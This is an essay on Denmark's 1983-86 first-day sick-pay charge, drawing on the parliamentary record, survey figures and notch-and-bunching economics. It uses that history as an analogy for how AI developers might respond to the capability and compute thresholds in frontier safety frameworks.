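# Denmark's sickness waiting day and AI safety thresholds: does charging for one category push behaviour into the next?

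## Waiting days and AI safety thresholds: the two rules compared

From April 1983 to the end of 1986, Danish employees who fell ill lost their pay for the first day away from work. Critics said that employees responded by staying away longer or by recording the day as something other than sickness. AI governance now relies on similar rules, under which a developer takes on heavier duties once a model crosses a set threshold. The Danish complaint raises the question of whether AI developers respond to such thresholds by reducing the risk or by moving their training, testing or reporting to the side with lighter duties.

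### How the waiting day worked

In Denmark around 1980, sick pay came in two forms. Some employees had a right to their ordinary wages while ill, under a statute, a collective agreement or local custom. Most others drew sickness benefit, which replaced 90 per cent of earnings up to a ceiling. The employer paid this benefit for the first five weeks and the municipality paid it after that. Since April 1973, benefit had been paid from the first day of absence (US Social Security Administration, 1975).

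A waiting day (*karensdag* in Danish and Swedish) is a first day of absence for which the employee gets neither wages nor benefit. Denmark had two forms of sick pay, wages and benefit, so the government needed two bills to create a waiting day. Both appear in Folketingstidende, the record of the Danish parliament. The benefit bill, *Lov om ændring af lov om dagpenge ved sygdom eller fødsel* (1982), moved the start of benefit to the second full day of absence. The wage bill, *Lov om begrænsning af løn under sygdom* (1982), removed the right to wages for the first full day, up to eight hours' pay.

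Employees lost the first day's pay of each sick spell, whether the spell lasted one day or ten. A spell was one unbroken period of absence, from the first day away to the return to work, so someone who was ill from Monday to Wednesday lost only Monday's pay. Both bills exempted a relapse of the same illness within twelve calendar days of the return, but a new illness brought a second charge.

Whether an employee lost pay also depended on the kind of absence. In March 1983, a fortnight before the rule took effect, the social affairs minister, Palle Simonsen, went through the ways around it in a debate recorded in Folketingstidende's *Første behandling af lovforslag nr. L 148* (1983). Work injuries, relapses and chronic or long-lasting illnesses were exempt. Employees could also use a day of holiday instead of losing the pay. Each of these categories was close to an ordinary sick day but free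 of the charge.

### How AI safety thresholds work

Most companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models have published a frontier safety framework, a policy stating which findings about a model trigger which safeguards. In its survey *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, counted twelve companies with such a policy, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2025*, the frameworks are tools for managing specified risks, and many of the measures are voluntary.

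A threshold is a value or finding that triggers additional requirements under a rule. Company frameworks mostly use capability thresholds, which depend on what a model can do. OpenAI's framework, for example, has a threshold called High for biology and chemistry. A model reaches it once it can meaningfully help someone with only basic technical training create a known biological or chemical threat.

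A tier is the set of duties that apply between one threshold and the next. A model above OpenAI's High threshold needs safeguards before release and security controls during development. A model above the next threshold, Critical, also needs safeguards against severe harm during development, even if OpenAI doesn't plan to release it. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced the first model to reach Critical, in cybersecurity. With the right tools, Astra can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each step.

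Legislators have also used a cruder measure, the compute threshold, which counts the arithmetic operations (floating-point operations, or FLOP) used to train a model. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) gives the standard example, the EU's AI Act, which presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations (ten million billion billion). The count is a proxy for capability, because models trained with more operations tend to be more capable.

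A developer can work out a compute count from its own records. A capability finding takes more work, and it depends on elicitation, the effort testers put into drawing out a model's best performance. A model that fails a task on the first plain request may manage it on the twentieth attempt, with better instructions and a few software tools, so a low score can mean a weak model or a weak test. METR found a stated intention to elicit full capabilities in seven of the twelve policies. Developers report their safety tests in a system card, published when they release the model. For most outsiders, the card is the main evidence of which tier the model belongs in.

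### Four responses to a charged category

After a rule of this kind takes effect, the payroll may show fewer first sick days, or system cards may show fewer models above a threshold than people expected. At least four kinds of behaviour could produce that result, and we cannot tell them apart from the count alone.

One is real reduction, where the thing the rule charges for becomes rarer. Tove Niemann of the Progress Party, an anti-tax party that had voted for the waiting day, suggested in November 1983 that it had worked this way. In Folketingstidende's *Første behandling af lovforslag nr. L 66* (1983), she describes long-serving employees who resented colleagues for repeatedly taking a so-called sick day next to the weekend, and she credits the law with a better working environment. Her account is hearsay from a supporter, but the mechanism is plausible enough. Absence can also fall without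 any drop in illness, as when a worker comes in with a fever.

For an AI developer, real reduction means making the risk itself smaller, by slowing down or adding protection. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published in August 2026, describes something like this. After early evidence suggested that Astra might meet the Critical threshold, the company strengthened its monitoring and security and used the new safeguards to guide the pace of development. The new monitoring used real resources, with a computing overhead that Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, put at about 20 per cent. But the threshold was not the only cause. OpenAI also pointed to a recent security incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and its account does not show how much the company would have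 done without the threshold.

People may instead change what they actually do, moving into a neighbouring category that the rule penalises less. With a waiting day, the obvious neighbour is the longer absence. The French central civil service had a waiting day from January 2012 to January 2014. In *Effects of the one-day waiting period for sick leave on absenteeism*, Cazenave-Lacroutz and Godzinski (2017) compared its staff with private-sector employees, whose rules did not change. They found no effect on the total prevalence of sick spells, but the distribution of their lengths did change. Evidence from Sweden also suggests such a shift. In *Temporary Disability Insurance and Labor Supply*, Pettersson-Lidbom and Skogman Thoursie found that total days of absence fell when Sweden abolished its waiting day. The same reform raised benefits for short absences, however, so abolishing the waiting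 day may not explain the whole fall.

An AI threshold could have a similar effect. A developer planning a training run slightly above 10^25 operations could stop slightly below that threshold and use the spare computing power to let the finished model work longer on each answer. The risk might not fall, even though the training run really would be smaller.

Relabelling changes the reported category but not the underlying conduct. The everyday Danish example is an employee at home with flu who records the day as holiday. Simonsen had mentioned this option himself, and Folketingstidende's *Lov om ændring af lov om dagpenge ved sygdom eller fødsel* (1986), the bill to repeal the waiting day, notes that some groups of employees had better chances than others of using holiday or time off in lieu. Even this is not quite pure relabelling, because it uses up a day of holiday, so the employee will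 work on a day they would otherwise have had off.

The purer Danish cases are allegations by two politicians, neither of whom gave a number. Erik B. Smith, a Social Democrat, cited press reports of people under pressure to seek the chronic-illness exemption because they had occasional headaches. Agnete Laustsen, a Conservative, accused the trade union confederation LO of inviting employees to report false work injuries, after LO sent out a circular with a very broad interpretation of "work injury".

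The AI counterpart is weak elicitation. If testers make only a half-hearted attempt to draw out a dangerous capability, the score can stay below the threshold and the system card then lists the model in the lower tier, even though the model is the same as it would have been after a thorough test. Intent matters, but it is hard for outsiders to judge because a team that ran out of time could publish the same card as a team that preferred a low score.

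Both the real shift and relabelling are forms of substitution, in which someone changes category *because* the rule burdens one category and not its neighbour. A company that trains a small model because small models are cheap to run has not substituted, even if the model falls just under a compute threshold.

The last response is non-reporting, where the case never enters the record. Elisabeth Bruun Olesen of the Left Socialists gave what amounts to a Danish example in Folketingstidende's *Første behandling af lovforslag nr. L 23* (1985). She argued that people in senior posts could set their own hours and work from home, so the waiting day did not affect them in the same way. A manager who works from bed for a day may be as ill as anyone else, but the payroll office has no absence to deduct pay for. An AI developer could similarly avoid a record by never testing for a capability, or by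 testing for it and keeping the result inside the company. METR found commitments on when or how often to test in nine of the twelve policies. Under the other three, a missing test would not break any published schedule.

To tell these responses apart, an investigator has to look beyond the category the rule targets. In Denmark that meant checking holiday records, injury reports and how long sickness absences lasted. For AI it would mean checking models just below a threshold, models that companies use internally but don't release, and how much effort went into each test result.

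### Where the comparison breaks down

Because this is an argument by analogy, the Danish case can suggest what to look for around an AI threshold, but it cannot show that any developer behaves this way. Four differences between the cases also limit how well even those suggestions apply to AI.

The most obvious difference is in the numbers. Denmark had about 900,000 public employees alone, according to Knud Lind of the Progress Party in the March 1983 debate. With that many people, a statistician can compare groups and see whether a pattern is larger than chance would produce. METR lists only twelve AI developers, and each trains only a few frontier models a year, so two or three models just under a threshold could easily be a coincidence. However, a developer plans a large training run well in advance, with staff who know where the thresholds are, so it may be better able to shift into another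 category than an employee who wakes up ill.

A capability is also much harder to count than a sick day. An employer knows whether a worker turned up, even if nobody can be sure how ill the worker was. Deciding whether a model gives a novice "meaningful" help with a weapon takes judgement, and companies word the test differently. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) argues that company thresholds are often impossible to compare or audit, so a firm can claim much the same safety commitments as its competitors while holding itself to weaker ones, which pressures the others to follow. Compute thresholds largely avoid this problem because compute, like sick days, can be counted, but they don't measure the danger itself.

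The two rules also differ in who sets them. An AI company with a voluntary framework writes the threshold, runs the test, reports the result and can revise the threshold. Neither Danish employees nor their employers wrote the waiting-day law, although many private employers declined to apply it. Constantin reported that OpenAI was rewriting its framework in August 2026, after Astra had come close to the Critical threshold. Such a revision may be a sensible response to new evidence, and it may make the rule stricter. But no Danish employee could revise the waiting-day rule, and the four responses above leave out this option.

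The two rules also have different purposes. Elsebeth Kock-Petersen, social affairs minister in 1985, told parliament that the government had introduced the waiting day to save money, not to stop people from shirking. Lind had earlier given two aims for the law, one of them to cut unnecessary absence, so its supporters did not all agree. A rule meant to save money can succeed without changing anyone's behaviour, because every unpaid first day is a saving. It can also succeed despite some relabelling, because the worker who spent a day of holiday on the flu gave the employer an extra day's work later in the year. AI thresholds are meant to reduce risk, so relabelling undermines them more easily. If a weak test puts a dangerous model in the lower tier, the model is released with fewer safeguards and is as dangerous as before.

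## Denmark's waiting day, 1983 to 1986: what the parliamentary record shows

The Danish parliament passed the waiting day in eleven days. A new four-party centre-right government had inherited a large budget deficit in September 1982, and Palle Simonsen introduced both sick-pay bills on 5 October. According to Folketingstidende's *Tredje behandling af lovforslag nr. L 4* (1982), the third reading of the benefit bill followed on 16 October. The rule took effect on 1 April 1983. By then the Social Democrats had tabled a bill to repeal it, and parties on the left tried again in each of the next three years. The government proposed repeal in October 1986, and the waiting day ended on 1 January 1987.

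Much of the evidence about how the rule worked comes from the debates on those repeal bills. Members cited the survey figures that suited them, so it matters who gave each number and what it counted.

### What the law charged for

Simonsen first proposed a wider rule than the one parliament passed. His original wage bill, *Forslag til lov om begrænsning af løn under sygdom* (Folketingstidende, 1982), would also have denied employees the first day's pay when they stayed home with a sick child or had hurt themselves at work. Eight days later he removed both provisions in amendments printed in the committee report, *Betænkning over forslag til lov om begrænsning af løn under sygdom* (Folketingstidende, 1982).

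The amendments dealt with obvious complaints about fairness. They also left two categories of absence unpenalised, unlike the ordinary sick day. The first was a child's first day of illness, for which some collective agreements gave parents paid leave. The ministry assumed that parents used this right far less than they could. It put the cost to the public sector at about 100 million kroner a year at the current rate of use, and at 160 million if parents used the right in full. The second was work injury, which the ministry expected to cost much less. The estimate in Folketingstidende's *Betænkning over forslag til lov om ændring af lov om dagpenge* (1982), the report on the benefit bill, was 20 million kroner a year for the whole labour market.

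Simonsen narrowed the exemption for chronic illness at the same time. His first draft exempted employees who had produced any documentation in advance. The amended version exempted only those with a "section 12 agreement", which the municipality had to approve beforehand and which freed the employer from paying the benefit. He argued that without this requirement, employers and employees would dispute medical evidence before labour-dispute bodies that had no doctors to help them.

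A relapse within twelve days was exempt from the waiting day. According to the notes to Folketingstidende's *Forslag til lov om ændring af lov om dagpenge ved sygdom* (1982), the count ran from the first working day after the earlier spell of sickness. Suppose someone returned to work on Monday 2 May 1983 with a lingering cough. If the cough sent them home again on Wednesday 11 May, they lost nothing more, but if they held out until Monday 16 May, they lost a second day's pay. An employee who caught something new on 11 May also lost a day's pay, and so had a reason to report it as a relapse. The Progress Party wanted to drop the relapse rule because it expected tens of thousands of disputes over what counted as a relapse.

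The rule penalised some employees for trying to work while ill. In Folketingstidende for 30 November 1983, the Social Democrat Mette Groes described employees who turned up ill, went home after a couple of hours and lost pay for both that day and the next. Her party colleague Erik B. Smith linked the problem to collective agreements that gave no right to benefit for the day an employee went home early. Employees under those agreements lost less pay if they stayed home from the start or stayed at work all day.

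### What else changed in April 1983

A comparison of Danish sickness absence before and after 1 April 1983 measures more than the effect of the waiting day, because the period in which employers had to pay sickness benefit grew from 5 to 13 weeks on the same date. The waiting day would save private employers money on first sick days. The government wanted that money for the treasury, so it made employers pay for eight more weeks of each long illness and raised their contributions to unemployment insurance.

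The longer payment period makes any change in the average length of spells hard to interpret. It gave employers a new reason to follow up long absences, or to avoid hiring people who seemed likely to have them. If long spells became shorter as a result, that could hide a simultaneous rise in two- and three-day spells, because both affect the average.

Municipal records changed as well. In the notes to the benefit bill, the ministry estimated that about 55 per cent of the completed municipal cases that had lasted more than five weeks ended before the thirteenth week. Employers now took over the payments in those cases, so the number of municipal benefit cases would have dropped sharply even if nobody's health or behaviour had changed.

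The same package limited sickness benefit to about two years. New employees also had to work for eight weeks, rather than three, before the employer owed them benefit.

Absence had already begun to fall before the waiting day was introduced. The committee report on the benefit bill contains figures for 1977 to 1981 from Dansk Arbejdsgiverforening, the Danish employers' confederation. Days of absence per employee stayed between 10.1 and 10.8 until 1980, then fell to 8.8 in 1981. The 1981 figure covers only the first two quarters, but a later ministry table gives 8.9 for that year. Anyone comparing 1980 with 1984 would therefore attribute to the waiting day a fall that happened two years before it began.

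### Who lost a day's pay

Knud Lind of the Progress Party noted in Folketingstidende for 15 March 1983 that the law gave the authorities no way to force an employer to apply the waiting day. In the same debate, Groes listed firms that had already refused, including Novo, Texas Instruments and the Faxe brewery. The Social Democrats added the airline SAS and the engineering firm Haldor Topsøe in Folketingstidende's *Betænkning over forslag til lov om ændring af lov om dagpenge* (1983). According to Groes, the employers called the law a step backwards that would spoil good relations at work and complained about the administration.

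Firms that refused to use the waiting day still bore the cost of the 13-week payment period. Simonsen told parliament in November 1983 that the state had secured its saving through the longer payment period, whether or not a firm used the waiting day.

The first survey evidence came from October 1983, six months after the rule began, when Socialforskningsinstituttet, the Danish national institute of social research, included questions about the first sick day in a general-purpose survey of 763 respondents. Members discussed the results in parliament on 30 November, as recorded in Folketingstidende. About half of the employees could use a day of holiday or time off in lieu. Just over 20 per cent still received their pay for the first day, and 1 per cent had a section 12 agreement. The remaining employees, just under 30 per cent, could not avoid losing the money.

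The burden differed a great deal between groups. In the private sector, 34 per cent of employees were still paid for the first day, while no public employees were. Groes also gave the share in each group who had no alternative to a pay deduction:

| Group | Share with no alternative to losing pay |
|---|---|
| Private sector, white-collar | 9% |
| Private sector, skilled manual | 36% |
| Private sector, unskilled manual | 47% |
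| Public sector, white-collar | 25% |
| Public sector, manual | 50% |
| Public sector, unskilled women | 57% |
| Public sector, unskilled men | 44% |

The survey's broad pattern is believable, but the smaller differences are less certain. With 763 respondents in a simple random sample, chance can move a result of 50 per cent by about three and a half points in either direction. The margin is much wider for a subgroup such as unskilled women in public jobs, so the gap between 57 and 44 per cent may be partly due to chance. Simonsen used the survey inconsistently. He opened the debate by citing it as proof that about 80 per cent of employees received no pay for the first day. After his opponents quoted the breakdowns, he said he would not dare to base future decisions on 763 people.

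The survey also found that half of the employees had the option of using holiday or time off in lieu, but the figures quoted in parliament do not show how many did so, or how often.

Simonsen preferred a survey that the employers' confederation had carried out among about 800 firms that normally supplied its absence statistics. In those firms, about 90 per cent of manual workers and 80 per cent of white-collar staff "settled" the waiting day in the prescribed way, which could mean a pay deduction, a day of holiday or a day off in lieu. An employee who lost no pay could therefore count as compliant, so the survey does not show how many people had a financial reason to change their behaviour.

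The most thorough study was *Sygefravær og karensdag* ("Sickness absence and the waiting day"), a 1986 report by AKF, the research institute of the Danish counties and municipalities. The government used the report's figures in the notes to its repeal bill, Folketingstidende's *Forslag til lov om ændring af lov om dagpenge ved sygdom* (1986). AKF found that only 57 per cent of private employers applied the waiting day. It estimated the direct cost of repeal at 1.6 billion kroner, of which about 860 million would fall on public employers and 740 million on private ones. A year earlier, the social affairs minister had estimated the public employers' share at about 550 million.

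The employers' confederation had a much higher figure for coverage, which Grethe Larsen of the Socialist People's Party recalled as close to 85 per cent in Folketingstidende's *Første behandling af beslutningsforslag nr. B 4* (1986). She pointed out that it covered only the confederation's own members. The two numbers can both be right, because AKF's figure, as the government reported it, is a share of employers, whatever their size. If large firms applied the rule more often than small ones, a clear majority of private employees could have worked under it even though little more than half of employers used it. Groes, however, quoted the 57 per cent as a share of private employees rather than employers.

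### Did people stay away longer?

The claim that sick spells had lengthened rested mainly on one study, published in early summer 1985 by Kommunernes Landsforening, the association of Danish municipalities. Members argued about it that October, as recorded in Folketingstidende's *Første behandling af lovforslag nr. L 13* (1985). Elisabeth Bruun Olesen of the Left Socialists said the study clearly documented that spells had grown longer since the waiting day began, and that the municipalities had saved nothing as a result. Agerschou of the Socialist People's Party described the finding as a rise in sickness absence, which is a slightly different claim. Total absence can rise because people fall ill more often, while average spell length can rise without anyone staying away longer if one-day absences drop out of the count.

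Thor Pedersen of Venstre, a liberal party in the government, replied that corresponding figures for state employees showed just as clearly that spells of absence had *not* grown longer. He also disputed the quality of the municipal study and predicted that AKF would prove him right. Neither side gave the average length of a spell before and after April 1983, or a count of spells by length, so we can't tell from the exchange who was right.

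Both sets of figures came from employers with a stake in the answer. When the waiting day began, the government cut its grants to the municipalities by the amount it expected them to save, just under 450 million kroner a year. Any municipality that saved less lost money, and several had asked to be rid of the rule. The state's figures suited the government, which had introduced the waiting day. Inger Marie Bruun-Vierø of Radikale Venstre, the small centre party whose votes the government needed, said that none of the existing studies was documented well enough to show that it was sound. Her party had its own reason to postpone a decision, but her assessment seems fair on the evidence quoted that day.

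The length of spells mattered so much because longer spells could cancel the saving. Under the waiting day, an employer that normally paid full wages during illness saved one day's pay per spell. If the average spell then grew by a day and the number of spells stayed the same, the employer paid as much in wages as before and lost an extra day's work per spell.

A ministry table from before these arguments shows how easily the averages could mislead. The committee report of April 1983, in Folketingstidende, compares sickness absence in the three Scandinavian countries in 1981:

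| Country | Sick days per employee | Sick spells per employee | Average days per spell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denmark | 8.9 | 2.3 | 3.9 |
| Norway | 17.7 | 2.4 | 7.4 |
| Sweden | 20.8 | 1.6 | 13.0 |

The last column is the first divided by the second. In its note on the table, the ministry warned that Sweden in effect already had a waiting day, so its one-day spells were presumably missing from the statistics. Sweden's average may therefore have been long partly because the authorities did not count those spells. This cannot be the whole explanation, since Norway's average was also nearly twice Denmark's and the ministry mentioned no waiting day there. Still, officials knew in April 1983 that a waiting day could lengthen the recorded average without lengthening any illness, but nobody raised this in the October 1985 debate.

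Critics gave two explanations for why spells might grow longer, one of them medical. Bruun Olesen argued that people who go to work ill become properly ill and then take longer to recover. Groes made a similar argument in October 1986, without giving figures. She said employees used to take a single day off to stop a bout of flu early, but now put off reporting sick until they needed more than three days to get well. She had also told parliament before the rule began that over a third of employees went to work at least once a quarter when they should have stayed at home. Working while ill was already common, so the medical explanation requires that it became more common after April 1983, and none of the speakers gave a figure for that.

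The other explanation was that employees who had already lost the first day's pay would lose little or nothing by staying off for the second and third, so they had less reason to hurry back. In Folketingstidende's *Første behandling af lovforslag nr. L 60* (1986), Addi Andersen of the Centre Democrats, one of the parties that had introduced the rule, recalled the slogan "take 3 sick days and pay for 1". The slogan is decent evidence that people had noticed the incentive, but it doesn't show how many acted on it. Andersen used it only to argue that the savings were hard to calculate.

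In 1985 Erik B. Smith made the broader claim that many private firms had dropped the waiting day because it did not pay. He said they had found that people stayed away longer and that the atmosphere at work suffered. This is a reasonable guess about the firms' motives, but several of the firms that Groes had named refused before the rule took effect, so they cannot have been reacting to longer absences.

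Supporters of the rule also made an unproven claim. In November 1983, Knud Andersen of Venstre said that the information so far seemed to confirm an improvement in public health, but he gave no numbers either.

Elsebeth Kock-Petersen, then social affairs minister, told parliament in October 1985 that she had asked AKF to estimate the direct cost of repeal and whether repeal would change sickness absence. When the government presented its repeal bill a year later, it quoted AKF's direct cost and said indirect effects would add to it, but gave no figure for them. In the debate on 30 October 1986, Groes cited the AKF report for its findings on coverage and on which groups had the most absence. No one in that debate or the one on 5 November quoted an AKF figure for the length of spells. The claim of longer spells is therefore supported by two plausible mechanisms but only one study, which is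 contested.

### Allegations of relabelling

The government had recommended the most widely available way to avoid the charge. When Simonsen introduced the bills, in Folketingstidende's *Skriftlig fremsættelse* (1982), he explained that he had calculated the savings by assuming that sickness would stay the same. If people instead used more holiday or time off in lieu, he expected the saving to appear as lower total absence, and he counted that as a success. The Social Democrats and the Socialist People's Party argued that this substitution broke the law on holidays, which made any agreement to give up holiday rights invalid, and that a holiday presupposes a healthy employee.

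The other allegations were that employees used categories they were not supposed to use for an ordinary illness. Supporters of the waiting day made most of these allegations, and none included figures for how many people did this.

The size of the work-injury category depended heavily on who defined it. The ministry had estimated that exempting work injuries would cost 20 million kroner a year. According to Groes, the government hoped to save 750 million on the waiting day. The union confederation LO reckoned that work injuries caused 40 per cent of all sickness absence. If close to that share of first sick days had moved into the exempt category, most of the ministry's calculation would have been wrong.

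The procedure made abuse possible but not easy. As Simonsen described it in Folketingstidende in March 1983, the employer and employee would normally settle between themselves whether an injury came from work. The employee did not have to claim compensation or report the injury to an insurer. If the two disagreed, the municipality would advance the money only on clear evidence, which in practice meant an accident. An employee who falsely attributed an injury to work therefore needed either a compliant employer or convincing evidence of an accident. The abuse might also leave no trace in the insurers' statistics, where an investigator would look for it.

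**A child's first sick day.** In November 1986, Pia Kjærsgaard of the Progress Party claimed that employees had "found a new rhythm" in which work injuries and the child's first sick day had become pure routine. She named no source, and her party wanted to keep the waiting day and add another. A rise in use of the child's first sick day was at least possible, since the ministry's 1982 estimate put actual use of the right below full use.

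But relabelling could also run in the opposite direction. Groes had complained in November 1983 that parents whose agreements gave them no right to stay home with a sick child had to report themselves sick and lose a day's pay. Some parents who did have the right may also have reported themselves sick before 1983, when they lost no pay by doing so. If they switched to the child's sick day once the waiting day began, the records became more accurate. A rise in recorded children's illness could therefore include both new false reports and the correction of earlier misreporting.

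The allegation about chronic illness is the only one that a survey figure helps to check. Besides Smith's press reports about headaches, Agerschou complained that the illnesses covered by section 12 agreements were becoming vague. In the October 1983 survey, only 1 per cent of employees had such an agreement, or about eight of the 763 respondents. The category may have grown later, but after six months it was far too small to explain much of any change in ordinary sick days. The need for approval in advance probably helped keep the number low. Someone who wakes up with flu can ring the office and ask for a day of holiday, but cannot get a section 12 agreement that morning.

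### Why the government repealed the rule

The government gave two main reasons for repeal in October 1986. In the notes to the repeal bill, in Folketingstidende, the new social affairs minister, Mimi Stilling Jakobsen, wrote that the waiting day had affected groups unequally. It had covered relatively more people in the public sector than in the private sector, and access to the holiday option had also been uneven. She added that the improved economy now made repeal affordable. Longer spells were not among the main reasons given.

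The parties behind the law gave much the same account when they debated the bill on 5 November. Aase Olesen of Radikale Venstre said the only argument for the waiting day had been the state deficit of 1983 and 1984, which they had since dealt with. She blamed employers in particular for the rule's uneven effects. Hanne Severinsen of Venstre said many private employers had ignored the law, so public employees had felt most of its effects. Kofod-Svendsen of the Christian People's Party objected that the burden had fallen mainly on women and on low-paid public employees. A year earlier, his party colleague Glønborg had defended the principle of a charge but suggested a smaller one spread over several days.

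The order of events also makes it unlikely that AKF's research prompted the decision. In 1985, Radikale Venstre's party conference had called for abolition before the end of 1986, on the condition, according to its spokeswoman, that the rule turned out to save nothing. Folketingstidende records that in the debate on 30 October 1986, Stilling Jakobsen listed the promises made since then, with some sarcasm. As early as March, a committee majority had backed abolition from 1 January 1987, and the finance minister had included it in his August budget. AKF's report came out on 1 September. It confirmed that coverage was patchy, but the parties had already agreed to end the rule.

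The effect of the repeal is in one respect easier to isolate than that of the introduction. The government's bill kept the 13-week payment period, but a committee majority supported returning to five weeks, according to Folketingstidende's *Betænkning over forslag til lov om ændring af lov om dagpenge* (1986). The municipalities needed time to change their computer systems, so the shorter period was to begin on 1 April 1987 and apply only to new illnesses. That left three months with no waiting day but with the 13-week period still in place. Comparing the first quarter of 1987 with the first quarter of 1986 would avoid the main confounder of 1983, although a bad flu winter in either year could still distort the comparison.

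## The economics of a fixed charge at a threshold

The Danish critics claimed that the average sick spell had grown longer and that individual people were staying away longer. These claims need different explanations. A fixed charge on the first day can easily raise the average, but it gives people already at home no new reason to stay there. By the same theory, whether an AI developer would stop at a compute threshold depends heavily on how large the charge is compared with the value of a bigger model.

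### Kinks, notches and bunching

Much of this theory comes from research on income tax. Kleven (2016) distinguishes two kinds of break in a tax schedule in *Bunching*, a review of the method. At a kink, the tax rate on further income rises, but total tax doesn't jump. At a notch, total tax jumps as soon as someone crosses the line.

Suppose income tax is 20 per cent and anyone earning more than 100,000 euros also owes a flat 1,000 euros. A person who earns 100,000 takes home 80,000. A person who earns slightly more takes home about 1,000 less, and has to earn 101,250 to get back to 80,000.

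Bunching is an unusually large number of cases just on the cheaper side of a threshold, with a gap on the other side. Kleven and Waseem (2012), in *Behavioral Responses to Notches*, explain the gap in two steps. Anyone earning between 100,000 and 101,250 could have more money and more free time by earning exactly 100,000, so that range should be empty whatever people's preferences are. The gap extends somewhat further because someone who would otherwise earn 102,000 keeps only 600 euros of the last 2,000 and may prefer the free time. The gap ends with the person who is indifferent between stopping at the threshold and earning their best income above it.

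Kinks give people much weaker reasons to move. Saez (1999), in *Do Taxpayers Bunch at Kink Points?*, examined US tax returns from 1979 to 1994 and found clear bunching only at the income where tax starts. Even there the incomes formed a hump rather than a spike, as we should expect if people can't control their income to the dollar.

Notches produce a stronger response, but many people still do not react to them. In Pakistan, where each tax bracket began with a notch, Kleven and Waseem found sharp bunching below the thresholds. In the range just above them that should have been empty, about 90 per cent of wage earners and 50 to 80 per cent of the self-employed did not respond. Some could not easily adjust their income, and others seem not to have understood the rule. The absence of bunching is therefore weak evidence that a threshold is harmless.

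Researchers can separate real changes from relabelling by comparing what people report with a record that somebody else supplies. Kleven and Waseem compared wage earners' taxable income with the wages their employers had reported, and concluded that about two-thirds of the response was real. Saez (2010) studied a US tax credit for low earners and found bunching at the first kink only among the self-employed, which a simple model of tax evasion can explain. Self-employed people report their own income, much as AI developers report their own test results.

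### What a first-day charge does to a sick spell

The waiting day created a notch at the start of a sick spell. Let B(d) be the value to an employee of staying home for d days, p the pay lost per day under the old rules, and F the extra loss on the first day. A spell of d days is then worth B(d) − pd − F, and going to work is worth zero.

The fixed charge F is the same for every length of spell, so it cancels out when the employee compares two days at home with three. It affects only the decision to report sick. In this simple model, every spell either keeps its old length or disappears, and the ones that disappear are mostly short. Someone with a slight cold may not think a day at home is worth losing a day's pay, but someone with pneumonia will still stay home.

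The Danish slogan "take 3 sick days and pay for 1" describes the average price of a day, which falls as the spell gets longer. But the second and third days cost an employee the same as before April 1983, so someone who already wanted only one day off had no new financial reason to take three.

Some sick-pay rules reward a longer spell. In Chile, the first three days are unpaid and full pay starts on the fourth, but anyone away for at least 11 days is also paid for the first three. An employee who extends a spell from 10 days to 11 thus receives four more days' pay for one more day at home. Barone (2023), in *On the Design of Paid Sick Leave*, compared actual claims with medical guidance on recovery times and found that 11-day claims were 4.55 percentage points more common than expected from the guidance. Denmark had no such refund, so its rule gave employees no comparable reason to stay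 off work until a particular day.

The simple model predicts that a first-day charge will reduce the number of spells at some lengths and raise it at none. If the number of ten-day spells rises while health and the other rules stay the same, the prediction is wrong, and some employees must be responding in a way the model leaves out. A rise only in ten-day spells' share of all spells would be consistent with the model.

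### Why the average spell is misleading

A composition effect is a change in an average that occurs because some cases disappear, while the rest stay the same. Suppose a workplace has ten sick spells in a year, six lasting one day, two lasting three days and two lasting ten. Introducing a waiting day could have either of two results. In the first, four of the one-day spells disappear. In the second, two of those four employees go to work sick, get worse and take three days off each.

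| | 1-day spells | 3-day spells | 10-day spells | Total days | Average spell |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the charge | 6 | 2 | 2 | 32 | 3.2 |
| Four short spells vanish | 2 | 2 | 2 | 28 | 4.67 |
| Two of the four return as 3-day spells | 2 | 4 | 2 | 34 | 4.25 |

The average length rises in both cases and is highest in the one where nobody stayed away longer, so a longer average does not show that anyone did. Total days are more informative, since they fall from 32 to 28 in the first case and rise to 34 in the second.

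The employer's wage bill could be misleading in a different way. If the employer pays full wages from the second day, it pays for 32 days of absence before the charge. With the charge, it pays for 22 days in the first case and 26 in the second. The wage bill would therefore fall in the second case even though the workplace loses two more days of work.

Totals can also mislead, because a fall in short spells and a rise in long ones can cancel out. Pettersson-Lidbom and Skogman Thoursie therefore avoided average length in their study of Sweden's reform. They estimated how many workers started a spell, how likely a spell was to last beyond each length from 1 to 100 days, and how many days people missed in total. Together, these measures would distinguish all three rows of the table.

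Even a full set of spell lengths doesn't show what happened to the missing spells. The four employees might have gone to work, or they might have stayed at home and called it holiday. Cazenave-Lacroutz and Godzinski, in *Effects of the one-day waiting period for sick leave on health-related absences* (2017), used a survey of employees partly because employer records depend on the reason employees give for an absence, and a waiting day gives them a motive to change it.

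### What could make individual spells longer

If longer spells really become more common, something besides the price of the first day must have changed. Cazenave-Lacroutz and Godzinski suggest three possible causes.

Groes and Bruun Olesen argued in the Danish parliament that delay makes the illness worse. If so, short spells should fall at once, while long spells should rise only later, as people's health deteriorates. Studies of Germany's 1997 cut in sick pay provide some evidence against this argument. They found no decline in health, although the cut applied to every day of absence and not only the first.

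Employees fear that if they go back too early, they may relapse and lose another first day's pay. Suppose the chance of this is 30 per cent if they return today and 10 per cent if they return tomorrow. One more day at home then saves them, on average, a fifth of a day's pay. Unlike the charge itself, this saving depends on how long they stay away.

Fear of a second charge explains the Danish case poorly, because a relapse of the same illness within twelve days was exempt. Only later relapses or new illnesses could have brought another charge. Pettersson-Lidbom and Skogman Thoursie favour this explanation for Sweden, but they note that an illness within three weeks of the last spell did not count as a new one there. If that rule also spared people a second waiting day, the motive should have been weak in Sweden too. Comparing spells just before and after a change in the relapse window would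 be a good test.

Employers can have a similar motive. In Norway, employers pay for the first part of an absence and the state pays for the rest. *The Sick Pay Trap* (Fevang, Markussen and Røed, 2014) found that this discourages firms from taking back long-term sick workers, who might relapse and start a new period at the firm's expense. The longer employer period that Denmark introduced on the same day as the waiting day could therefore have lengthened some long absences.

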